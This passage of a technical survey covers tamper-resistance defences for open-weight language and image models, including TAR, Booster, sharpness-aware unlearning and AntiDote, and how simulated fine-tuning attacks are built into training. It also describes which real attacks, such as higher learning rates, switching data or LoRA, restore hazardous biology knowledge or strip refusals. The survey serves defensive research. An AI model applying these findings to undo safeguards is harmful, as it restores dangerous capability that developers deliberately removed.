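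The loop needs this preparation. With Random Mapping alone, the model scored 27% on the WMDP biology questions before any attack and 62% on average afterwards. With the loop alone, it scored 47% before attack and 36% afterwards. With both, it scored 28% and 35%. The loop alone gave a higher score before attack than after because the tamper-resistance gradient comes only from attacked copies, so no term in the update directly reduces the hazardous knowledge in the weights that the developer will release.

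The algorithm as written runs several separate attacks in each round and averages their gradients. That would be slow, so Tamirisa and colleagues run a single attack and measure the loss at points along it, for example at every fourth step. The copy after four steps counts as the result of a short attack, the copy after eight as the result of a longer one, and so on. A 64-step run then supplies 16 attacks with little more compute than fine-tuning for one. These attacks aren't independent, since they share data and a learning rate.

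The attacker trains on 80% of the harmful data, and the developer measures the loss on the other 20%. If both used the same examples, the developer might only make those examples hard to memorise and leave the subject as easy to learn as before. Tamirisa and colleagues took this precaution from *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018), which reported worse performance without it. Every measurement within a round uses the same batch, so changes in the loss reflect the attack rather than different examples.

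The tamper-resistance loss itself depends on the safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, it is low when the attacked copy remains very uncertain about the next token, and for refusal when the copy still prefers refusing to complying. The retain loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

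$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, and $h$ is the model's activations. The second part keeps these activations close to those of a frozen reference model. The paper describes this reference model in two ways, which matters for reimplementing TAR. The pseudocode uses the model before the initial safeguard, whereas the equation uses the model after it.

Much of the engineering goes into saving memory. Common optimisers store running averages for every weight, and this loop uses two optimisers, one for the attacker and one for the developer. Tamirisa and colleagues create a new optimiser for the attacker in every round and move the developer's off the graphics processors while the attack runs. They also compute each gradient as soon as the attack reaches a measuring point and add it to a running total, because waiting until the end would require keeping the intermediate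 results of every measurement in memory at once. Even so, training used eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Other defences use the same loop with different parts. Zloczower and colleagues write the general form as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\text{SimAttack}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_h)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ keeps the released model safe and useful, $\mathcal{D}_h$ is harmful data, and $R$ is a penalty on the attacked copy. At least six of their fifteen defences fit this form. Booster simulates one harmful step and penalises the drop in harmful loss that it causes. CTRAP also simulates one step, but trains the attacked copy to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token, which makes it a self-destruction defence. A developer can therefore switch between the two strategies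 by changing $R$ and leaving the loop as it is.

### Ordinary meta-learning has the opposite aim

The loop comes from meta-learning, the study of how to train models that learn new tasks quickly. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the standard method, known as MAML. With one inner step at learning rate α, it solves

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)\big)$$

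The index $i$ runs over a set of tasks. For each task, the researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model on a few examples, measures its loss on new examples, and changes the original weights so that this loss will be lower next time. Finn and colleagues describe the resulting model as easy to fine-tune, because small changes in its weights greatly reduce the loss on a new task. A defender instead wants such changes to reduce the harmful loss as little as possible.

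MLAC is close to MAML with the sign reversed for the harmful task. TAR differs more from MAML because the developer's loss is generally different from the attacker's.

Reversing MAML's aim also makes the problem less well defined. MAML trains starting weights that are close to good solutions for many tasks, while a defender wants weights that are far from good solutions to the harmful task. Countless settings of the weights meet that condition, so the defence, unlike MAML, needs a retain loss to preserve harmless abilities. The two goals also conflict, because harmful and harmless answers use much of the same grammar, facts and reasoning.

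MAML also works on a shorter time scale, since it optimizes for good performance after one or a few steps. A defender needs the harmful loss to stay high for as many steps as the attacker chooses to run. This favours a long inner loop, but lengthening the loop makes the gradient harder to compute properly.

### What the first-order gradient leaves out

To update the original weights, the developer needs to know how a small change in them would alter the loss after the attack. Suppose the attack consists of $k$ plain gradient steps with learning rate α, taking the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_k$. Following the derivation by Nichol and colleagues, the chain rule gives

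$$\nabla_{\theta_0}\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta_k)=\Big[\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\big(I-\alpha H_j\big)\Big]\,\nabla_{\theta_k}\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta_k)$$

$I$ is the identity matrix. $H_j$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the attacker's loss curves at step $j$. The factor on the right is an ordinary gradient, computed on the attacked copy. The product in brackets, called the Jacobian, describes how a small change in the starting weights affects the weights after the attack.

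The Jacobian is the hardest part to compute. For eight billion weights, each Hessian has eight billion rows and columns, so software never writes it out in full. It computes only the Hessian's effect on a given vector, which takes extra backward passes through the network. This calculation also needs the weights from every step of the attack. At two bytes per weight, 64 copies would fill about a terabyte, while the eight processors used for TAR had 640 gigabytes in total. Recomputing parts of the path would save memory but take more time.

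Long attacks also make the exact gradient shrink toward zero, because the final weights depend less on the starting weights as the number of inner steps grows. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem for meta-learning in general.

The first-order approximation replaces the Jacobian with the identity matrix. It treats the attack as a fixed displacement, so that if the original weights moved slightly, the attacked weights would move by the same amount. The developer can then compute a gradient on the attacked copy and apply it unchanged to the original. TAR uses this approximation, which its paper also calls a straight-through estimator, a general term for treating a difficult operation as if it passed gradients through unchanged.

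In ordinary meta-learning, the shortcut has little effect on accuracy. On an image-recognition test with five categories, Finn and colleagues measured 48.1% accuracy with the first-order gradient and 48.7% with the full one when the model saw one example per category. With five examples per category, the figures were 63.2% and 63.1%. The shortcut made the network computation about a third faster. They suggest that such networks are nearly linear over short distances, which would make the second derivatives small. But they used small networks and short inner loops, so the result is weak evidence about a 64-step inner loop on a large language model.

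*A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees*, a 2024 paper, notes that the resulting bias is irreducible, so averaging over more simulated attacks would not remove it. The bias depends on the curvature of the attacker's loss. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the share of a change that survives $k$ steps is roughly $(1-\alpha h)^k$. With α = 0.1 and 64 steps, for example, about 0.1% of the change survives if $h$ is 1, and about 94% survives if $h$ is 0.01. The first-order gradient treats both as 100%, so part of each update goes into changes that the attack will wipe out.

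The approximation keeps the essential step of computing the gradient at the attacked weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) hypothesizes that this helps because ordinary unlearning may leave the circuits that carry harmful knowledge dormant. A dormant circuit contributes nothing to the output, so backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, cannot locate it. The simulated attack reactivates the circuit in the copy, where backpropagation can locate it.

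The hypothesis is consistent with MLAC's failure without an inner loop, and with the finding by Che and colleagues that one gradient step restored much of the knowledge that unlearning had apparently removed. It also fits hundreds of small experiments by the MUDMAN researchers, in which nearly every method raised the loss on the forget set but relearning usually brought it straight back down. Their method adds other components to the same loop, and it outperformed TAR in a comparison that limited the loss of MMLU accuracy to one percentage point.

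Nichol and colleagues explain mathematically why the first-order shortcut keeps some of the information in the full MAML gradient. They show that the MAML gradient lowers the average loss and also makes the gradients from different batches of a task more alike, so that a step on one batch helps on the next. The first-order gradient does both, but the second only half as strongly. If a defence reverses the gradient's sign, as MLAC does for the harmful task, the second effect is reversed too, and training on one batch helps an attacker less with the rest. The derivation holds only when the learning rate times the number of steps is small.

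Rajeswaran and colleagues get an accurate gradient without storing the inner loop's path by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. If the inner loop reaches its optimum, the Jacobian depends only on the end point, and computing the gradient takes no more memory than a single inner gradient. This works well when the fine-tuner is cooperative. In a defence, though, the penalty means the developer would simulate an attacker who prefers to stay close to the released weights, and real attackers have no reason to do that.

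### A worked example with one weight

The following example is purely illustrative. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, and the harmful loss is

$$L(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$$

The attacker wants to reach $w=1$. The released model has $w=0$, and the attacker takes three steps with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, so $w$ goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271. The distance left is 0.729, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.266.

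The defender wants the loss after those three steps to be as high as possible. At the attacked weight, the slope of the loss has size 0.729, and the loss rises as $w$ falls. The first-order method uses this slope to update the original weight. The exact method first multiplies it by 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, the fraction of a change in the original weight that remains after three steps, which gives 0.531. With an outer learning rate of 0.5, the first-order update moves the original weight from 0 to −0.3645. The table compares the same attack from both starting points.

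| Attack steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w$, undefended | 0 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.271 | 0.344 | 0.410 | 0.469 |
| $w$, after one defensive update | −0.365 | −0.228 | −0.105 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.194 | 0.275 |

The update appears to work against the attack that the defender simulated, because three steps now leave the attacker roughly where the undefended model started. But an attacker who takes three more steps gets everything back. Zloczower and colleagues criticize this whole family of defenses because the training objective covers only a limited simulated attack, and nothing enforces the protection beyond that attack.

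More outer updates add little protection. Each one multiplies the weight's distance from the harmful solution by 1.3645, which adds about three steps to the attack. After ten updates, the weight is 22 times as far away as at the start, but the attacker needs only about 30 extra steps.

A retain loss stops the weight from going that far. Suppose ordinary ability is best at $w=0$ and the retain loss is $w^2$. The first-order updates then settle at about −0.57, where the attacker needs a little over four steps. With the exact gradient they would settle at −0.36, the true optimum of the combined objective, where the attacker needs about three. The bias of the first-order gradient therefore leaves the model slightly more resistant than is optimal under the developer's chosen weighting, with a retain loss two and a half times as high.

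Real networks have billions of weights and much more complicated losses, but distance and curvature also appear in the general theory. Rosati and colleagues use a standard worst-case result for gradient descent, in which the number of steps needed to bring the gradient down to a size ε grows as

$$k \sim \frac{\big(L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|\big)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $L$ is a constant that bounds the curvature, and $\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|$ is the distance from the starting weights to the attacker's solution. They doubt that increasing this distance is a promising defense, because a pretrained model already lies close to good solutions for many tasks, and methods designed to push the weights away from the harmful solution have proved ineffective. They also doubt that trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum would work, because such minima are rare in large networks, hard to find and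 easy to escape.

The remaining factor is curvature. In the single-weight example, suppose the defender flattens the harmful loss tenfold, to $\tfrac{1}{20}(w-1)^2$. Each attack step now covers a hundredth of the remaining distance instead of a tenth, so halving the distance takes 69 steps instead of about 7. The attacker can cancel this slowdown by raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1, which brings the count back to 7. The higher rate is safe because the flatter loss tolerates a learning rate ten times as high before the steps overshoot and diverge.

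Rosati and colleagues expect simple flattening to fail for this reason, though they think a more selective kind might offer some resistance. Their own method makes the loss much steeper in a few directions. This forces the attacker to use a learning rate so low that the updates have almost no numerical effect, at least until the attacker works out how to undo the change.

Their tests of a TAR model show how much the learning rate matters. At the lowest rate they tried, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was still only 31% after 510 steps of relearning. At five times that rate, accuracy reached 61% after about 126 steps, and at ten times, it reached 64% after about 66 steps. Doubling the rate from five to ten times the lowest roughly halved the number of steps, as in the example with one weight, but thirty times the lowest rate still took about 66 steps. A developer who simulates attacks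 at only one learning rate could therefore mistake a slow attack for a strong defence.

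## Choosing how to simulate the attack

How the developer simulates the attack largely determines how much compute the training loop needs and what range of real attackers the finished model can resist. A developer can fine-tune the copy for dozens of steps, as in TAR, or replace fine-tuning with something that needs much less compute. Some defences don't simulate an attack at all.

### Four templates

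Zloczower and colleagues sort their fifteen defences into four templates by the form of the training objective. All four start from the alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, which keeps the released model safe and useful. In the table, $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks, $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the loss on harmful answers, and $\mathcal{D}_h$ is harmful data. The developer computes $R_{\text{purge}}$ on harmful data and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}$ on harmful and ordinary data together.

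| Template | What the developer minimises | Stand-in for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$ | The worst change δ within a small allowed set Δ |
| Removal of harmful information | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)-\beta\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$ | None |
| Look-ahead simulation | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta')$, with $\theta'=\text{SimAttack}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_h)$ | A short attack on a copy |
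| Coupling | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | None |

Bounded perturbation is the approach closest to adversarial training on images. The developer looks for the small change to the weights or activations that most damages the safeguard, then trains the model to stay safe despite it. Vaccine, for example, perturbs the activations at every layer while training the model to refuse. LoX is meant to have a similar effect without additional training, by amplifying the main directions in which safety training moved the weights.

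The penalty $R_{\text{purge}}$ is meant to remove harmful information by stripping useful structure out of the model's activations on harmful text. Representation noising does this by pushing the activations towards random noise, in the hope that little structure will remain for an attacker's gradient updates to use. But the developer never examines an attacked copy, so the objective doesn't measure whether fine-tuning can rebuild the structure. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why representation noising may fall short.

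MLAC and TAR use look-ahead simulation, a two-loop method. Coupling methods, such as SEAM and SDD, train the model so that progress on harmful data damages its ordinary abilities, and they do this without simulating an attack.

The templates overlap. Zloczower and colleagues list the defence AntiDote under bounded perturbation in their tables and under look-ahead simulation in their text. AntiDote trains against hostile adapters, which make limited changes to the weights, but a second network computes these adapters afresh from the model's current state.

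### How many steps to simulate

Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each for 1,000 steps with biology texts held out from training. In every version, the attacker's loss stayed high for a while before it dropped. Longer simulations made this plateau higher and longer, which the researchers describe as a way to gain robustness by using more compute. The first-order gradient becomes less accurate as the simulation gets longer, but evidently not enough to cancel the benefit, at least up to 64 steps.

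The protection also lasted well beyond the simulated attacks. In one 1,000-step attack on a model trained with 64-step simulations, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, a value that corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about one in 1,100. For about the first 200 steps, the attacked model's predictions stayed close to uniform over its vocabulary, as the tamper-resistance loss had trained them to. The protection from LLMU, an older unlearning method, failed in under 20 steps.

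How far this extends is less certain. When Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack five times with the data in different orders, the model resisted in every run for about 500 steps, roughly eight times the simulated length, but the results then diverged. A single favourable run at 1,000 steps is therefore weak evidence of resistance.

Most of the computation goes to the attack steps. One round of TAR takes about 81 gradient computations: 64 for the attack, 16 for the tamper-resistance loss and one for the retain loss. An eight-step attack would reduce the total to 11.

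Reusing points along a single attack saves a lot of computation. Separate attacks of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps would take 544 steps, compared with 64 when they share one path. Tamirisa and colleagues took the idea from snapshot ensembles, a technique that saves several models from a single training run and combines them. Attacks on the same path differ only in length, so any other variety has to come from changing the attacker between rounds.

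### Which attacks to include

For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues drew each round's attacker from a set of six. The six formed three pairs, and the two attackers in each pair used different learning rates. The first pair trained on one collection of forget-set texts and the second pair on another. The third pair began with ordinary text from the retain set and switched to forget-set text at a random point, on average two-thirds of the way through.

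The researchers added the switching attackers after finding that an attack of this kind broke earlier versions of TAR. They then measured how much the addition helped, using accuracy on the WMDP biology questions after an attack:

| Simulated attackers | Average over all 26 test attacks | Average over the two switching attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without switching | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| With switching | 35.2% | 29.7% |

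The second column shows that a developer can repair a known weakness. Accuracy after the switching attacks fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, even though these attacks ran for 500 steps and the simulated ones for only 64.

The first column is more encouraging, because most of the improvement came from attacks other than the two switching attacks. If all 26 attacks count equally, those two account for only about 2.2 of the 9.7 points, and the other 24 improved by about eight points each on average. One possible explanation is that harmless training moves the weights before the harmful training begins, so the defence has to hold over a wider region than the one around the released weights.

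According to the paper's appendix, the test version of the switching attack ran in the opposite order from the simulated one, with forget-set text first and ordinary text second. If so, the protection carried over to an attack that the developers had not simulated exactly, which makes the result stronger.

The six attackers all updated every weight and used the same optimiser and batch size. The 26 test attacks also varied these choices, and TAR resisted most of them, but its results were uneven against LoRA-style attacks and some unfamiliar learning rates. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that further patches could easily fix this. The switching experiment supports them, but only for weaknesses that a developer finds before release. After release, an attacker can succeed by finding one weakness that was left unpatched.

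The refusal version of TAR used even less variety. Its three simulated attackers trained on the same dataset and differed only in learning rate.

### One harmful gradient step

Booster reduces the simulated attack to a single step. Let $f$ be the loss on examples of safe answers and $h$ the loss on examples of harmful ones. Huang and colleagues minimise

$$f(\theta)+\lambda\Big[h(\theta)-h\Big(\theta-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\Big)\Big]$$

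The part in square brackets is the attacker's progress, or how far the harmful loss falls after one step of length α in the attacker's preferred direction. MLAC is designed to keep the attacker's loss high, whereas Booster is designed to slow its fall.

Each update requires three gradients: one on safe examples, one on harmful examples, and one on the same harmful examples after the simulated step. Like TAR, Booster leaves out the second-order term. The developer runs this training only once, before anyone fine-tunes the model. Huang and colleagues see that as an advantage over defences that add computation to every customer's fine-tuning job.

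For a small α, the expression in brackets is roughly α times the length of the harmful gradient, so Booster in effect penalises steepness. The one-weight model with harmful loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ shows a complication. A step of length α towards the harmful solution at $w=1$ lowers the loss by

$$\alpha(1-w)-\tfrac12\alpha^2$$

This gets smaller as $w$ approaches 1, so the penalty alone would push the weight towards the harmful solution. The slope is small both on a high plateau, where the attacker makes no progress, and at the bottom of the valley, where the attack has already succeeded. Only the loss on safe answers keeps the model away from the bottom.

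Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker is a customer of a fine-tuning service who mixes harmful examples into an otherwise ordinary dataset. They tested Booster with four ordinary tasks, including sorting news stories and solving school mathematics problems. Booster reduced the average harmfulness score by up to 17.26% compared with Vaccine and up to 20.08% compared with representation noising, with similar accuracy on the customer's task.

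The test favoured Booster in one respect, because the 5,000 harmful examples used to train it came from the same distribution as the attacker's, though the examples themselves were different. A developer who can't predict what kind of harmful data an attacker will use should expect less protection.

### The worst change within a small radius

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, don't simulate fine-tuning at all. They ask which small change to the weights would do most to undo the unlearning, then train the model to withstand it:

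$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, which is low when the model has unlearned the material, and $\ell_r$ is the retain loss. The attacker may change the weights by any δ whose total length is at most ρ. Fan and colleagues assume the attacker tries to maximize the forget loss, which the defender tries to minimize, so this is a true min-max problem like the one in adversarial training for images.

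Finding the worst δ exactly would be hard, but over a short distance the loss is nearly a straight slope. The worst change is then a step directly uphill:

$$\delta^*\approx\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2}$$

The developer takes this step, computes the forget gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Each update needs three gradients instead of the two in ordinary unlearning. Other researchers developed this technique, called sharpness-aware minimisation, to help models perform well on new data. It favours weights in a flat region, where small changes make little difference.

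Fan and colleagues tested it on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, with three unlearning methods. One of them, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats the forget-set texts as answers the model should avoid. The table shows their results converted to accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. The attacks trained the model on 20, 40 or 60 forget-set examples, in one pass unless the heading gives a different number.

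| Method | No attack | 20 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| NPO, random perturbations | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| Gradient difference | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% | 43% |
| Gradient difference, sharpness-aware | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% | 46% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% | 57% |
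| RMU, sharpness-aware | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% | 57% |

The method slowed relearning in every case and barely changed general ability. Perturbing in the worst direction gave more protection than averaging over random perturbations, especially against repeated training on the same 20 examples. But training on 60 examples brought the best version back up to 55%, and this attack is far weaker than the 500 steps used to test TAR. The largest gains also came with the two unlearning methods that left MMLU scores well below RMU's 57%.

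RMU benefited least. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU unlearning by changing only three of the model's 32 layers, while the attacker can change all of them. Robustness improved when they perturbed seven layers during training instead of three. This suggests that a simulated attacker should be able to change at least as much of the model as a real one.

The developer also has to choose the radius. Fan and colleagues tested three radii on a model that had memorised the Harry Potter books, measuring how much text it could reproduce word for word after relearning. The score was 67.5 with plain unlearning, 70.9 with a radius of 0.001, 58.4 with 0.01 and 53.0 with 0.1. The largest radius gave the best protection on this measure, but the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep fell from 34.7 to 23.9. They chose 0.01.

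That is a tiny distance compared with real fine-tuning. The first step of Adam, a standard optimiser, changes each weight by about the learning rate. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the highest that Fan and colleagues tried for their own unlearning on WMDP, a step that changes seven billion weights has a total length of about

$$10^{-5}\times\sqrt{7\times10^{9}}\approx 0.8$$

or some 80 times the radius. The formula covers every direction of attack, but a real attacker could leave the covered region in one step. Any protection after that depends on the flat region extending further than the training required.

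To a first approximation, this method adds ρ times the length of the forget gradient to the loss, much as Booster adds a penalty on the harmful gradient. Both make the model flatter around the released weights, so they face Rosati and colleagues' objection that an attacker can respond to flattening by raising the learning rate.

### A network that generates hostile adapters

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) trains a second network to play the attacker. When the model processes a harmful prompt, this network reads a layer's activations and produces a LoRA adapter, which is a correction to that layer's weights. The network is trained to make the adapted model prefer a harmful answer to a safe one. Generating an adapter takes one pass through a fairly small network, which the researchers say is orders of magnitude faster than a single step of fine-tuning.

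The two sides train in turns. While the attacking network learns, the model stays fixed. Then the network stays fixed while the model learns to resist its adapters by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_{\text{adv}}(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{adv}}(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x)\big)$$

$\pi_{\text{adv}}$ gives the patched model's probabilities, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the patched model still gives the safe answer a much higher probability. The developer computes a separate loss for general ability with the adapter removed. Because the attacking network keeps learning, the model can't learn to resist just one fixed attack.

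Sanyal and colleagues also present this as a way to avoid the biased first-order approximation, because the gradient can flow through the attacking network. But the resulting gradient is accurate for a different attack, since the network tailors a new adapter to each prompt, while a real attacker makes one lasting change that has to work for every prompt. The training also covers only low-rank changes that the network has learned to make, although the paper assumes an attacker with no limit on method or budget.

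Training AntiDote requires little hardware by the standards of this field. Sanyal and colleagues used three NVIDIA A6000 graphics processors, compared with eight larger ones for TAR. AntiDote also saves memory by training only a LoRA adapter on the defended model. On a 12-billion-weight model, it needed 73.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 82.5 for Booster, and training times were similar.

AntiDote was tested on ten models with between 0.6 billion and 27 billion weights. The attack fine-tuned each model on a mixture of 20% harmful and 80% ordinary data. On the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, 9.8% of answers to harmful prompts were unsafe after the attack with AntiDote, compared with 44.2% with ordinary safety training, 33.0% with TAR and 13.5% with Booster.

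Sanyal and colleagues say that AntiDote consistently had the lowest harmfulness, but their tables include exceptions. Booster did slightly better on one of the ten models (9.6% against 9.8%) and clearly better in a test that mixed harmful data with school mathematics problems (6.5% against 8.8%). The 20% mixture is also more like an attack on a fine-tuning service than one on open weights.

### Longer attacks on image models

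Research on image models developed alongside the work on language models. *SOPHON* (2024) introduced the term non-fine-tunable learning for training a classifier or image generator so that people can't adapt it to restricted tasks. In tests on seven restricted tasks and six model architectures, fine-tuning a protected model took nearly as much work as training one from scratch, or even more. The attacks used three fine-tuning methods and five optimisers.

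This success did not transfer easily to language models. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted SOPHON's losses to Llama-3-8B and tuned the method heavily, but the biology version scored only 27.2% on MMLU subjects it was meant to retain. Its score of 28.3% on WMDP after attack is little evidence of resistance, because the model had almost no knowledge before the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues also developed a competing method, so their result doesn't rule out a better adaptation.

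In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) compared short and long simulated attacks. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open-weight image generator, and a tool that artists use to add an almost invisible pattern to pictures before publishing them. They trained the model to produce a meaningless high-contrast image whenever someone tries to edit a marked picture. The attacker removes this protection by fine-tuning the model to reconstruct marked pictures normally.

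Their short simulation took three to five steps from the current weights θ. For the long simulation, they also ran the attack once per epoch for a full pass through the training data and recorded the resulting change in the weights, Δ. Each short attack during that epoch then started from θ + Δ instead of θ. This let them simulate an attack that was already well underway without repeating the long run at every update. As in TAR, they used first-order gradients and treated Δ as fixed.

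The protection score measures how different an edit of the marked picture looks from the same edit of the clean one. A model with no protective training scores 0.225.

| Training | Protection before attack | After 20 epochs of attack | Fidelity on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective training only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| With long simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

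Before the attack, the three models looked about equally well protected. One epoch of attack removed the protection from the first two, so the short simulation had no lasting effect. The long simulation preserved most of the protection for all 20 epochs, but it made ordinary images clearly worse. The drop from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels means that the squared error relative to the original model's output roughly tripled.

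Kang and colleagues also compared the weight changes from each simulation with those from a real attack to find out why the short simulations were a poor guide. Three simulated steps covered only 2% of the distance that the real attack covered in ten epochs, while the long simulation covered 59%. The direction of the short steps was slightly closer to that of the real attack at first, but the long simulation matched the later stages more closely.

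The long attacks took only 6.5 of the roughly 36 hours of training on one consumer graphics card. The loss function also mattered. When the researchers removed a term that penalised the attacked model for getting too close to the clean picture, the score after 20 epochs fell from 0.622 to 0.161.

These figures come from one generator, one protection tool and one attack. The attack changed only part of the model and was not designed to defeat the defence. A second training run with the same settings kept a score of 0.495 instead of 0.622. Kang and colleagues describe their result as a delay on a single consumer graphics card, "not security". Nobody has shown that the displacement method works on a language model, where five steps might be more or less of an attack than they are here.

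## Choosing what must be true after the attack

A simulated attack produces a copy of the model with weights θ′. The tamper-resistance loss defines what the developer wants to be true of that copy, and the choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of attack. In the image experiment by Kang and colleagues, dropping one term of the loss removed most of the protection that long simulated attacks had provided.

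An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can work by denying either one. Zloczower and colleagues call defences that try to keep the attacked copy safe "anchoring". Self-destruction defences try to destroy the copy's capability instead.

### High loss or high uncertainty

The obvious way to anchor a model is to keep the attacker's own loss high. An attacker who fine-tunes on hazardous text minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct next token $y_t$. Reversing the sign gives the developer a loss to minimise:

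$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')=\log p_{\theta'}(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

MLAC uses this loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC to Llama-3-8B, training diverged under many settings, because a logarithm has no lower limit and the developer can always gain by making the correct token less likely. They therefore capped the attacker's loss at 11.76, which is the loss of a model that gives equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary (the natural logarithm of 128,256).

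Even with the cap, training raised the attacker's loss sharply in the first few inner steps, but the loss soon fell again and stayed low for the rest of the simulated attack. An attacker who continued past those early steps still got a model that predicted hazardous text well.

Tamirisa and colleagues replaced the negated cross-entropy with negative entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the vocabulary $V$, so the developer minimises

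$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')=\sum_{v\in V}p_{\theta'}(v\mid y_{<t})\,\log p_{\theta'}(v\mid y_{<t})$$

Over 750 rounds of training with this loss, the attacker's loss rose at one inner step after another until it was high and nearly flat across the whole simulated attack.

An invented vocabulary of four tokens shows the difference between the two goals. Suppose that token A is correct.

| Attacked copy | A | B | C | D | Attacker's loss | Entropy |
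|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| What negated cross-entropy rewards | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.02 |
| What entropy rewards | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The confidently wrong copy may be easier to repair, even though it has the higher loss. To avoid the correct token so consistently, a model may need to represent which token is correct, and fine-tuning can then reverse how the model uses that information. Henderson and colleagues had found the same problem with swapped labels on a two-answer task. The entropy loss doesn't refer to the correct token, so the developer has no reason to teach the model to avoid it. This is only a possible explanation, since the experiment measured the losses and not what the model represented.

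High entropy also limits how well the attack can have worked. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a prediction with an entropy of 11 cannot give any single token a probability above about 9%, so the attacker's loss on any token is at least 2.4. A high cross-entropy at one moment does not guarantee that the model is uncertain.

The next table compares the losses on biology. General ability is accuracy on MMLU subjects outside the restricted field, and hazardous knowledge is accuracy on the WMDP questions.

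| Training | General ability | Hazardous knowledge before attack | After attack, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Entropy loss without simulated attacks | 65.0% | 33.2% | 65.8% |
| Capped negated cross-entropy, after simulated attacks | 49.1% | 31.2% | 50.6% |
| TAR, with entropy loss after simulated attacks | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The entropy loss gave almost no lasting protection when the researchers applied it only to the original weights, so it has to act on the attacked copy. Negated cross-entropy did worse than TAR on both general ability and resistance, and it left 6.5 points more hazardous knowledge after attack in both chemistry and cybersecurity. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, since the negated version adapts a competing method and may differ from TAR in other ways. The pattern of losses during training is better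 evidence for choosing entropy.

### Preferring to refuse

A refusal safeguard needs a different loss, because the developer wants the attacked copy to give a particular kind of answer. TAR uses the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Here the better answer $y_r$ is a refusal and the worse answer $y_h$ complies with a harmful request $x$:

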